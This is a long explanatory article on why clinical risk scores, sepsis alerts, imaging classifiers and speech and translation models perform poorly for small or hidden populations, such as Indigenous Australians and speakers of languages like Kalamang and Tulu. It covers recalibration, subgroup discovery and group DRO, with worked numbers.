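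Kinlay's evidence for good ranking was also weak. Heart disease becomes more common with age nearly everywhere, so almost any equation that includes age would pass his test. The equation ranked risk poorly between the sexes. For people aged 35–44, it predicted three times as many events per person-year in men as in women, but the observed rates were 9.2 per 1,000 for men and 10.5 for women. Neither side reported a c statistic. A later study of Indigenous people in Queensland put it at 0.67 for the 1991 equation, which means the equation ranked them better than chance but not especially well. Brown and colleagues give 0.80 for women and 0.74 for men in a general Australian sample.

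### Recalibration, step by step

That Queensland study, *Validation and recalibration of the Framingham cardiovascular disease risk models* (Hua, McDermott and colleagues, 2017), also tried to correct the equation. It used data on 1,448 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults from 26 remote communities who had a health check between 1998 and 2000. Within five years, 10.0% developed cardiovascular disease, about 1.5 times the 6.8% predicted by the 1991 equation.

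The team recalibrated a newer Framingham equation, from 2008, which has this form:

$$P = 1 - S_0^{\,\exp\left(\sum_k \beta_k x_k \,-\, \sum_k \beta_k M_k\right)}$$

Here $x_k$ is the patient's value for risk factor $k$, $\beta_k$ is that factor's weight, and $M_k$ is its average in the population. $S_0$ is the share of people with average risk factors who stay free of disease over the period. Women and men have separate equations.

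Hua and colleagues kept all the weights but replaced the Framingham averages $M_k$ and $S_0$ with figures from the Queensland participants. The ten-year $S_0$ fell from 0.950 to 0.846 for women and from 0.889 to 0.811 for men. Both replacements are necessary. Diabetes affected 25% of the Queensland women and 4% of the Framingham women, and the local $S_0$ already reflects the extra disease this causes. Comparing a patient with the Framingham averages would count that disease twice.

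The local five-year $S_0$ for women is 0.931. A woman with average risk factors has an exponent of 1, so her risk is 1 − 0.931, or 6.9%. The equation adds 0.69 to a woman's weighted sum if she has diabetes. If the average woman's sum were higher by that amount, her exponent would be $e^{0.69} \approx 2$ and her risk would be 1 − 0.931², or 13.3%.

Recalibration brought the average predicted risk to 10.4%, close to the observed 10.0%, and nearly doubled the number of people above the 15% threshold, from 166 to 322. The c statistic changed little, from 0.671 to 0.674, because the weights stayed the same and so did the ranking of people within each sex.

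The results by age are less reassuring. Hua and colleagues report that the treatment manual for remote clinics used the 1991 equation with a 5% upward adjustment, which here means adding 5 percentage points to every prediction. The last column of the table below shows the effect of this simpler correction.

| Age | Observed five-year risk | 1991 equation | Recalibrated 2008 equation | 1991 equation plus 5 points |
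|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–34 | 3.5% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| 35–44 | 3.9% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 8.8% |
| 45–54 | 13.5% | 8.0% | 11.9% | 13.0% |
| 55–74 | 21.7% | 15.5% | 22.7% | 20.5% |

For people aged 35–44, the 1991 equation was almost exactly right, and recalibration made it worse. This is bound to happen when one correction covers groups with different errors. Matching the observed risks would require multiplying the 1991 predictions by 2.7 at ages 30–34, by 1.0 at 35–44 and by 1.4 at 55–74, so the overall ratio of 1.5 suits only some of these groups.

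Using a single multiplier for everyone can reverse the right treatment decision. Suppose a 40-year-old woman in the Northern Territory community has a predicted risk of 3% and a 60-year-old man has 8%. Adjusted by the ratios for their age and sex, their real risks are about 18% and 11%, so she needs drugs and he does not. Multiplying both predictions by 2.5 gives 7.5% and 20%, so the doctor treats him instead of her.

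Separate multipliers for each age and sex would avoid this, but each would be imprecise because it would be based on very few events (nine for that woman's group and seven for the man's). The multipliers may also not apply to other populations. At ages 35–44, the observed-to-expected ratio was 2.9 in the Northern Territory and 1.0 in Queensland, though the two studies counted different outcomes. Hua and colleagues warn that nobody had validated their chart in other Indigenous populations. Only about a fifth of Indigenous Australians lived in remote areas in 2011.

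*Performance of cardiovascular risk prediction equations in Indigenous Australians* (Barr, Barzi and colleagues, 2020) was a larger test, using pooled data on 3,618 people. Wang, Hoy and McDermott all contributed data, so it probably overlaps with the studies above. Four standard equations underestimated risk by 14% to 55%. The remote clinics' version was well calibrated overall but overestimated risk in younger people, as the last column of the table would suggest. Combined with the automatic high-risk criteria, it gave the best balance of true and false alarms, but it classified as high risk only 64% of the people who later had an event.

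### A new score from local data

Recalibration can't add a missing risk factor. In *Development and Use of Prediction Models for Classification of Cardiovascular Risk* (2019), Tran-Duy, McDermott and colleagues therefore built a new score using data from the same Queensland health check. They estimated missing measurements instead of excluding people, which let them use 1,583 participants, 142 of whom developed cardiovascular disease within five years. Their score uses sex, age, systolic blood pressure, diabetes, waist circumference, triglycerides (a blood fat) and protein in the urine (a sign of kidney damage).

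The new score's c statistic was 0.72, after a correction for testing it on the people it was built from. The recalibrated Framingham equation scored 0.73 on the same people. So adding kidney damage, one of the factors that Wang and Hoy had suspected was missing, did not improve how well the model ranked people by risk, at least with this many events. Calibration improved. Among the people each model put above 15%, the new score predicted an average risk of 25.0%, and 25.4% had an event. The recalibrated equation predicted 26.4%, but only 19.5% had one. This comparison is biased towards the new score because all its weights came from these participants, and Tran-Duy and colleagues had no second population to test it on.

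The score omits smoking, although more than half the participants smoked. Smoking added nothing to five-year predictions once the model included the other factors, with which it was correlated. It did matter over a longer follow-up, and the team stresses that quitting is still important. A shorter version of the score uses only sex, age, blood pressure, waist and diabetes status, and it ranked people just as well (0.72). This could help in a clinic far from a laboratory.

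The full 2012 guideline, with its automatic high-risk categories, put 28% of the Queensland participants at high risk, compared with 17% for the new score. These categories made up for much of the equation's underestimate, but not always in the right patients. If the new score is correct, the guideline missed about a quarter of the people at high risk (4% of all participants) and wrongly classed another 16% of participants as high risk.

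### A hospital score that did better

Unlike some other imported heart models, GRACE ranked Aboriginal patients by risk about as well as non-Aboriginal patients. GRACE is a set of scores that predict whether people in hospital with a heart attack or unstable angina will die in the following days or months. Its developers used data from 14 countries. In *Validation study of GRACE risk scores in indigenous and non-indigenous patients*, Bradshaw, Katzenellenbogen and colleagues (2015) tested three versions on 892 patients in Western Australia, 220 of them Aboriginal. The c statistics were between 0.75 and 0.79 in both groups.

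One plausible reason is that GRACE relies heavily on signs of the emergency itself, such as very low blood pressure or a cardiac arrest on arrival, which are dangerous for anybody. The Framingham equation predicts years ahead, for example from cholesterol at 40 to a heart attack at 45, so the factors it omits can affect the outcome more.

The evidence on calibration is much weaker because only 13 Aboriginal patients died within six months of admission, too few to compare predicted and actual deaths at different levels of risk. There are signs of the familiar problem of underestimating risk in younger patients. GRACE gives many points for age, and the Aboriginal patients were 52 on average, compared with 66 for the others. Among patients under 55, 16% of the Aboriginal patients died within five years of leaving hospital, compared with 5% of the others, although their average scores at discharge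 were similar (77 and 68). Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that the scores may need recalibrating.

### The equations in use now

Australia replaced the Framingham equation in 2023. It had no large national dataset that linked risk factors to later heart disease, so it used PREDICT, a New Zealand equation based on about 400,000 patients. In *Development and calibration of the 2023 Australian cardiovascular disease risk prediction equations* (2025), Paige, Banks and colleagues describe how they adapted it. They removed Māori and Pacific people from the data because these groups make up about a quarter of New Zealand's population but less than 1% of Australia's. They also dropped ethnicity as an input. They then multiplied each prediction by the ratio of Australian to New Zealand death rates for the person's age and sex. The multiplier is 1.3 for a 40-year-old woman and 0.8 for a 65-year-old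 man, which lowers a man's predicted risk of 14% to 11.2%.

Separate multipliers for each age and sex avoid the weakness of a single correction, but they come from national death rates, to which First Nations people contribute little because they make up only about 3% of the population. Paige and colleagues say that the available data did not allow a separate recalibration for First Nations people and that the equation may underestimate their risk. They had checked the equation only on the New Zealand patients whose data were used to develop it, and they call for validation in Australia.

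The guideline addresses this by recommending that doctors assess First Nations people from age 30, compared with 45 for most others, and by allowing them to move a patient into a higher risk category because of First Nations status. Doctors use their own judgment to decide how large that change in risk should be.

The guideline also lowered the threshold for drug treatment from 15% to 10%. According to *Assessing, communicating and managing cardiovascular disease risk*, a summary for prescribers, the two thresholds are probably comparable because the old equation overestimated risk. It did overestimate risk for Australians in general, but it underestimated risk for First Nations people, so the thresholds are not comparable for them.

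In *Distribution of Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (2026), Lazarevic, Bhat and colleagues applied the old and new guidelines to the records of 115,873 patients. The share at high risk fell from 17.6% to 9.7%, mainly because the new guideline has fewer automatic high-risk categories. Those categories had partly protected Indigenous patients from the old equation's errors. The study did not compare either guideline's results with later heart attacks, so it cannot show which was more accurate. It also did not test the step that lets doctors adjust for First Nations status, and it included only people aged 45–74, although the new guideline also covers First Nations patients aged 30–44.

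The United States adopted the PREVENT equations in 2023. Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe them as "race-free", which means that two people of the same sex with identical measurements get the same predicted risk whatever their ancestry. If one group has more heart disease for reasons the equations don't measure, the predictions will be too low for that group. Kaiser Permanente's *Study evaluates heart disease risk prediction across Asian ethnicities* (2026) reports that the equations ranked people well by risk overall, but overestimated risk for some racial and ethnic groups and underestimated it for others. For the same work, AJMC (2026), a medical news site, reports c statistics of 0.757 for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander adults and 0.764 for white adults.

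Those results don't establish how well PREVENT works for American Indians. The older Framingham equations overestimated coronary risk in Native American women but underestimated it in Aboriginal women. Researchers in the United States responded by recalibrating the equations and developing a separate one for American Indians.

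## Hospital models that fail at new sites and in unlabelled patient groups

The Framingham equation's weights are public, so researchers in Australia could work out where it went wrong. Hospitals also use models that companies keep secret. The best-studied of these is made by Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to more than half of U.S. hospitals. The model predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills patients unless doctors treat it early.

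### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. It scored every hospital patient every 15 minutes, and the software alerted staff when a score passed a cutoff. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation.

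The Michigan team compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, according to a summary by the U.S. heart and lung institute, NHLBI, even though it raised alerts for 18% of patients. Its c statistic was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Only 12% of alerts were for patients who had sepsis, so staff had to check about eight patients to find one case. The model caught just 7% of the cases that doctors overlooked.

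Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of U.S. health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about definitions. Because the definition changed along with the hospital, the drop to 0.63 doesn't measure the effect of moving the model alone.

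A later study at the same hospital found that the model's accuracy depended even more on when it made its predictions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an evaluation on 77,000 adults. Across all predictions made during a stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, barely better than chance, for those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, the usual test for an infection in the blood.

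The clearest evidence that the site itself affects a model's performance comes from a comparison of nine hospitals covering over 800,000 patient encounters. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, sicker patients and more people with cancer.

### The second version

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out. Hospitals got the new model in 2022. Epic switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires signs of failing organs as well as a suspected infection. It also replaced one set of fixed weights with a collection of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model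 Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 encounters at four U.S. health systems. The c statistic was 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. The new version still scored 0.80 to 0.90 when the team counted only predictions made before doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so it largely passes a test that the old version failed. But all four sites had first trained the new version on their own patients, so the study can't show how well it works without local training.

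| Health system | c statistic | Cutoff that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Even after local training, the same score means different things at different sites. If Michigan used Emory's cutoff of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and possibly far fewer.

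The last column covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before the hospital had a blood count for them. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that period, so Wong and colleagues excluded these patients. If Michigan counted them as misses, the share of cases caught at its cutoff would fall from 60% to about 42%.

Measured performance also depends on what is counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a c statistic of 0.86 for the new version when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when each prediction counts separately, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The second figure is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert. Epic said in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the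 old one.

Wong and colleagues also checked the new version by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no group for which it performed unexpectedly badly. But they put American Indians, Alaska Natives, Pacific Islanders, people from the Middle East and several others into one category, "other", so a failure specific to Alaska Natives would not show up in these results. At MetroHealth, this category had 756 encounters and seven cases of sepsis.

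### Several kinds of patient under one label

Sometimes a model fails a group that the records do not identify. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "hidden stratification" for this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A diagnostic label such as "lung cancer" covers several visibly different conditions. If nobody labels them separately, a model can do well on the common ones and badly on a rare one, and the overall score will not show this.

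One example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images already had one. The model's c statistic was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on those without. It had apparently learned to detect the drain, which is useless for diagnosis because patients with a drain have already been diagnosed. It tended to miss the untreated patients, whose lives may depend on a diagnosis.

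A model for hip fractures had a near-perfect c statistic of 0.994 and missed about 12 of 643 fractures. A radiologist classed 38 of the fractures as subtle, and the model missed about four of these. Subtle fractures made up 6% of all fractures but about a third of the misses, and they are the ones a doctor would most want help with.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the important subtypes in advance and label them in the test data, but they may leave one out. A doctor can look for a pattern in the model's mistakes, which is how a radiologist noticed the missing chest drains. An algorithm can also sort the images into clusters and compare their error rates. In the collapsed-lung data, simple clustering largely separated images with drains from those without: 84% of the images in the cluster with few errors had a drain, compared with 17%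 in the cluster with many. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, it did not separate the known subtypes.

### Groups found by an algorithm

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tried the clustering approach on a much larger scale in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They used 223,228 chest X-rays, most of them to train a model that detects an enlarged heart. The dataset has unusually thorough records of patients' age, sex, race, other illnesses and how each image was taken.

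To find groups, the team started with a second model, CLIP, trained on ordinary pictures and text. CLIP turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. The team compressed these lists and added the first model's estimated probability that each image showed an enlarged heart. They then used a clustering program to model 22,263 images as 15 overlapping clouds of points, adjusting each cloud's position and shape to fit the images as closely as possible. They assigned 22,281 other images to these clouds and calculated the heart model's accuracy in each. The team could sort the images without knowing which patients were ill, but needed that information to measure accuracy.

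Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.90 (0.92 in the paper's detailed results) across the groups the algorithm discovered, and from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded information. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the algorithm finds failures that ordinary audits miss.

The comparison makes the algorithm look better than it is, however, because the algorithm sorted patients partly by the heart model's predictions. In the group with an accuracy of 0.61, the heart model called nearly every image positive. It detected 98% of the enlarged hearts there but correctly identified only 2% of the normal ones, so its accuracy is roughly the share of patients who had enlarged hearts. An algorithm that groups positive predictions together is bound to find a group like this. The next-worst group had an accuracy of 0.76, not far below the 0.80 for patients with fluid in the lungs, a group that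 anyone could have defined from the records. The worst group was also the only one where the c statistic differed significantly from that of other patients, and a model usually ranks people less well when they all have similar scores, as in the nursing home example in the first section.

The heart model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts in a group made up largely of men with a high body mass index, with a margin of error of 10 points. It detected 47% among all severely obese patients, so checking that recorded category would not have revealed the problem. In a separate test, the team added a fake bright line and a fake hospital tag to the X-rays and made both more common in sick patients. The algorithm correctly separated all four combinations without any information about the marks, which shows it can find a hidden group when the difference is easy to see.

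The groups also depend on which model supplies the image features. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on medical data, four of the 15 groups were linked to lung disease, compared with none before. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that training teaches a network to ignore irrelevant differences in how an image was taken, so clustering its internal features may miss the differences that cause errors. This problem seems less serious when a separate model supplies the features. The groups that Bissoto and colleagues found differed most clearly in how the images were taken.

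### When the best model does worst

A hospital choosing between models would normally pick the one with the best results elsewhere. This usually works on average, because models that are more accurate where they were trained also tend to be more accurate in new places. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this pattern can reverse for a large share of the patients. The invented example below has three models and eight patients at a second hospital.

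| Model | Accuracy at first hospital | All eight patients | Six of them | The other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 4 right | 2 right | 2 right |
| B | 80% | 5 right | 4 right | 1 right |
| C | 90% | 6 right | 6 right | 0 right |

Model C performs best at both hospitals but worst for the last two patients. It may rely on a clue that works for most people but is misleading for these two.

Salaudeen and colleagues built an algorithm called OODSelect to find such patients. It starts with a grid that records which models were right about which patients at the second hospital. Each patient $j$ gets a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and the algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to minimize

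$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{first}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{second}}(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term is the correlation, across models, between accuracy at the first hospital and accuracy on the weighted patients at the second. Minimizing it selects patients at the second hospital for whom the models that did better at the first tend to do worse. The second term keeps the number of selected patients close to a chosen value $S$.

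The team trained 1,800 chest X-ray models on four collections of images and tested them on 71,433 images from another hospital system. The models' accuracy on the original collections had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on all the new images. On a selected 55,000 of the new images (77%), the correlation was −0.60.

An algorithm that searches for a pattern may find one by chance, so the team chose the images using some of the models and measured the correlation on others. The reversal persisted in those other models but did not appear in randomly chosen images. The correlation was near zero for the images that most models got wrong, so the selected images are not simply the hardest ones.

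Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, overstated the result when she told Jarvis (2026), for *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the model with the best average performance could be the "worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data", depending on the dataset. A correlation of −0.60 means that better models tend to do worse on those images. It doesn't show that the best model does worst, or measure how much worse the better models do. Their losses must be fairly small, because if they lose accuracy on 77% of the images but still gain overall, their average gain on the other 23% has to be more than three times their average loss.

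It is also hard to say who the affected patients are. Certain conditions of the lining of the lungs were only slightly more common among the selected images (68% compared with 61%). OODSelect also needs a correct diagnosis for every image and hundreds or thousands of models, so it is better suited to researchers testing benchmarks than to a hospital choosing a product.

### Training for the worst group

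Once developers know which group a model fails, they can change how they train it. Training reduces a model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied an alternative called group DRO (for "distributionally robust optimization"), which minimizes the loss of whichever group has the largest:

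$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. Switching abruptly from one group to another would make training unstable, so the method gives each group a weight $q_g$ and shifts the weights gradually:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights move. Suppose a majority has a loss of 0.2, a small group has a loss of 2.0, both start at a weight of 0.5, and $\eta$ is 0.5. The majority's weight is multiplied by $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$ and the small group's by $e^{1} \approx 2.72$. Dividing each by their total, so that they add up to 1 again, gives 0.29 and 0.71. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the weighted loss, so the small group has more than twice the influence of the majority. In ordinary training, a group that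 made up 0.1% of the data would have a weight of 0.001. If the small group's loss later falls below the majority's, weight shifts back to the majority.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on photos of birds, in which most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photos showed a waterbird against land. They also trained models to tell blond from dark hair in photos of celebrities, where 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos showed blond men. The table gives each model's accuracy on new photos from the group it classified least accurately.

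| Training method | Birds | Hair color |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full training | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, full training | 76.9% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% |

Average accuracy was above 91% in every case, including the one where the worst group's accuracy was 6.7%.

With full training, group DRO made no difference for hair color because a large network can memorize its training photos. The model got every training photo of a blond man right, so its loss on them was almost zero, and since $e^{0} = 1$, the group weights in the formula stopped changing. But the model had not learned to recognize blond men in new photos. Stopping early or adding a strong penalty on large values of $\theta$ prevents memorization. Without a training method that protects the rare group, either measure can make things worse, because a model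 that can no longer fit every photo will do poorly on that group.

Memorization is worst in the smallest groups. Even with a strong penalty, accuracy for the smallest group of birds was 15.4 points lower on new photos than on the training photos, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. A further penalty that grows as a group shrinks raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy by about three points.

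Group DRO also requires someone to label each training example's group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes newer methods that need fewer labels, and some of these methods focus on examples that are hard for the model. Instead of labels, Bissoto and colleagues used one of their discovered groups, which contained many patients with pacemakers. Training with group DRO raised the heart model's accuracy on pacemaker patients, averaged over sick and healthy people, from 70.0% to 73.2%. They tested this on only 200 labelled images, so the gain could easily be chance.

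### Which methods work for tiny populations

Algorithms that discover unlabelled groups can find a group only if it has enough members to form a cluster. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered only clusters of more than 100 images, and the smallest group that Bissoto and colleagues found had 223 images, or 1% of the test set. A community that made up 0.1% of that test set would have about 22 images, and the algorithm would almost certainly merge them into a larger group.

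The discovered group with many pacemakers had the second-lowest accuracy and an unusually high share of Pacific Islanders, the only ethnic group clearly linked to any cluster. Bissoto and colleagues report separate results for white, Black and Asian patients but not for Pacific Islanders, so it is unclear whether the model works worse for them or they just happened to be in a group with other problems.

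Tiny populations are often already identified, unlike the patients with untreated collapsed lungs. Staff at a hospital in Greenland know that their patients are Greenlandic and can test a model on them without clustering. But such a community can still contain hidden groups, such as Greenlanders with diabetes from the *TBC1D4* variant. A clustering algorithm with no genetic data would probably have missed them.

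Group DRO can help a small group, but the bird experiment makes this look easier than it is. The 56 waterbirds on land were enough because the model had already learned from other photos what waterbirds look like, and it only had to stop relying on the background. When the same inputs mean something different for the small group, as in the smoky village, the majority's data can't teach the model that meaning. If the group has no examples at all, group DRO has no loss to weight. If it has only two or three, developers may not even notice that the model fails on them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that someone who tries many settings may pick a model that got two minority examples right by luck.

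Looking through a model's mistakes works at any scale. A clinic with 20 missed diagnoses can't estimate error rates precisely, but a doctor can examine all 20 in an afternoon. The radiologist who spotted the missing chest drains did it by looking at the images.

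## Speech recognition and translation for languages with few speakers

Developers of speech and translation software can't read most of the languages it covers, so they rely on scores rather than examining its mistakes themselves. For a language with few speakers, a score may be based on a hundred sentences, or may come from another model with little ability in the language.

### Speech recognition in 1,600 languages

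Omnilingual ASR, which Meta released in November 2025, transcribes speech in more than 1,600 languages, including more than 500 that no speech recognition system had covered before. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built it. They first trained one part of the system, the encoder, on 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts, from which it learned the patterns of speech sounds. They then trained the whole system on transcribed recordings to turn those patterns into text. Transcribed speech is scarce, so the team paid for new recordings. They aimed for ten hours from ten native speakers in each of 350 to 400 languages, but could not always find ten people.

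The usual measure of accuracy is the character error rate (CER). It is the smallest number of single-character changes that would correct the software's transcript, divided by the length of the correct text:

$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra characters, and $N$ is the number of characters in the correct text. The German sentence *was kommt als nächstes* ("what comes next") has 22 characters, counting spaces. A version of the system trained without German wrote *vas comt als nekstes*, with four wrong characters and two missing, so its error rate was 6/22, or 27%. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough text. OpenAI's older Whisper small model averaged 111.7% on one test of 76 languages.

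The table shows how well the largest version of Omnilingual ASR did, by the amount of transcribed speech it had for each language.

| Transcribed speech for training | Languages | Average CER | Languages with a CER below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 3.1% | 236 (95%) |
| 10–50 hours | 881 | under 5% | 841 (95%) |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 18.0% | 195 (36%) |

The team's threshold for acceptable quality is one error in ten characters, which it calls very coarse. The team writes that about 90% of the languages in the top two groups meet the threshold, though its counts come to 95%. A version that produces text more simply met it for 34% of the languages in the bottom group. Since 195 languages in that group have error rates below 10%, the other 351 must average more than 22%. The team also left out languages with less than half an hour of test recordings, so those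 with the least data don't appear in the table.

The gap probably reflects the kind of speech recorded as well as the amount used for training. Many of the languages are in the system because of an earlier Meta collection of mostly religious recordings, which are cleaner and less varied than everyday speech. In one experiment, the system's error rate averaged 2.9% on that collection and 20.3% on the newly commissioned recordings, in which people talk freely about questions such as whether it is better to have a few close friends. The comparison isn't exact because the two collections cover different languages. But the system can meet the threshold for a language on scripture readings and still transcribe everyday speech poorly, for example in a clinic.

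Training on all the data as it came would have given each language a weight proportional to its hours of speech, much like the weighted average in the first section. The team instead picked training examples from each language $l$ in a collection with a probability proportional to

$$\left(\frac{n_l}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $n_l$ is the amount of transcribed speech in the language and $N$ is the total in the collection. With $\beta = 1$, a language with 10,000 hours supplies 10,000 times as many examples as a language with one hour. With $\beta = 0.25$ it supplies ten times as many, and with $\beta = 0$ the same number. Treating all languages and collections equally gave the lowest error rates for languages with little data, but it made the system worse on noisy recordings. The team settled on 0.25.

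### What an error rate of 18% does to a medical instruction

Suppose a nurse dictates "do not take more than two tablets a day". The sentence has 39 characters, so an error rate of 18% means seven errors. Both of these transcripts have exactly seven:

- du nott tak mor thann to tablits a day
- do take more than ten tablet a day

A patient could probably follow the first version, but the second reverses the instruction and could kill someone. The character error rate does not distinguish between them because it counts every character equally.

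If each character had an independent 18% chance of error, a five-letter word would be transcribed correctly with a probability of $0.82^5$, or 37%. For a language that just meets the 10% threshold, the probability would be 59%, so about two in five such words would still contain an error. Real errors tend to cluster, which leaves more words intact. Many small languages also have no fixed spelling, so some of the "errors" are spellings that a speaker would accept.

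### Adding a language with ten recordings

Omnilingual ASR also has a version for languages it was never trained on. The user supplies a few recordings with transcripts, which the model uses as examples when transcribing a new recording. Keren and colleagues tested this on 32 languages they had removed from the training data. The best version without examples had an average error rate of 26.3%, and ten examples reduced this to 14.4%. With examples, the model made one error in a German sentence, writing *komt* for *kommt*. Choosing examples that resemble the new recording cut errors by up to another 11%.

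The 14.4% can't be compared directly with the 18% for languages with up to ten hours of training speech, because the two figures come from different languages and recordings. Half of the 32 languages were well-documented ones like German. Still, a community of a few hundred people could produce ten transcribed sentences, even if it could never produce 50 hours of training speech.

### Learning a language from a grammar book

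Translating a language, unlike transcribing it, requires knowing what the words mean. Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea. It is practically absent from the web, but a linguist has written a 500-page grammar of it. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues gave language models this grammar in their prompts and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. The results suggested that a model could learn a language by reading about it. That would help many communities, because more than half of the world's languages have both a grammar and a dictionary.

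In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of the book helped a model translate. About 18% of its text is Kalamang sentences and words with English translations, and the rest is explanation. The researchers gave different parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, and had it translate 100 sentences. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation, in words and in short strings of characters.

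| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Example sentences and word pairs, as printed | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Aycock and colleagues conclude that almost all the benefit comes from the examples. Explanations fill more than 80% of the book, yet when translating into Kalamang, the model scored only 0.7 points higher with the whole book than with the glossed examples. When translating from Kalamang, it scored slightly lower with the whole book than with the printed examples and word pairs.

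Grammar seems to have been more useful than this conclusion suggests when it was attached to a particular sentence. A gloss is a form of grammatical analysis, a line under a sentence that gives the meaning and grammatical role of each part of each word. Adding glosses to the sentences raised the score for translation into Kalamang from 26.6 to 33.7, but didn't help with translation from Kalamang.

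For a community deciding what to collect, the advice is still to translate more sentences. Adding 400 sentence pairs to the whole book raised the scores to 43.7 and 46.1, a much larger gain than the explanations had produced. A small translation model trained on the book's sentence pairs came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book when translating into Kalamang, and it is much cheaper to run. None of the researchers speaks Kalamang, and they considered it infeasible to find proficient speakers to judge the output, so the scores don't measure how many of the translations a speaker would accept.

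*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) cites a study of Manchu, a nearly extinct language of China, in which dictionaries helped translation but grammar made no noticeable difference.

In *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu*, Devadiga and Chopra (2026) tried to get models to answer in Tulu, which has more than two million speakers in southern India but little text online. The models drifted into Kannada, a larger neighboring language, so Devadiga and Chopra wrote a prompt with verb tables and other rules, 50 Kannada words to avoid, and 10 to 15 sample exchanges. With this prompt, three models averaged 82% for grammatical accuracy. The average was 63% without the rules and 79% without the sample exchanges. When the prompt contained deliberately wrong rules, the best model's accuracy fell from 85% to 38%.

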